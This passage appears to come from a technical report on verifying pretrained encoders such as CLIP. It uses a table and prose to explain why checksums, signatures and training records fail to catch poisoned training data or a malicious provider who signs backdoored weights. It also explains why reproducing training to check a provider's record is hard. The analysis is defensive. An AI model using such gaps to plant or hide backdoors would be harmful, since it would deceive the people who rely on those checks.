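| Poisoned training data | Does not detect it | Does not detect it | Can help trace affected encoders later |
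| Malicious provider | Does not detect it | Does not detect it | Does not detect it if the provider lies |

If the original provider is the attacker, it can sign the backdoored weights itself, so the file's checksum will match and its signature will be valid. If an honest provider trains on poisoned data without noticing, its training record will correctly name the dataset, but the encoder will still contain the backdoor.

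Independent researchers could try to check a provider's record by repeating the training. For an encoder like CLIP this is very expensive, and the data may no longer exist in the same form, as with the missing links in CC3M. Training also involves random choices and small numerical differences between machines, so an honest repetition may produce different weights, and a mismatch would not prove tampering. A provider could make checking easier by keeping an exact copy of the data and letting outsiders observe the training, but the outsiders would still have to examine the data for poison.
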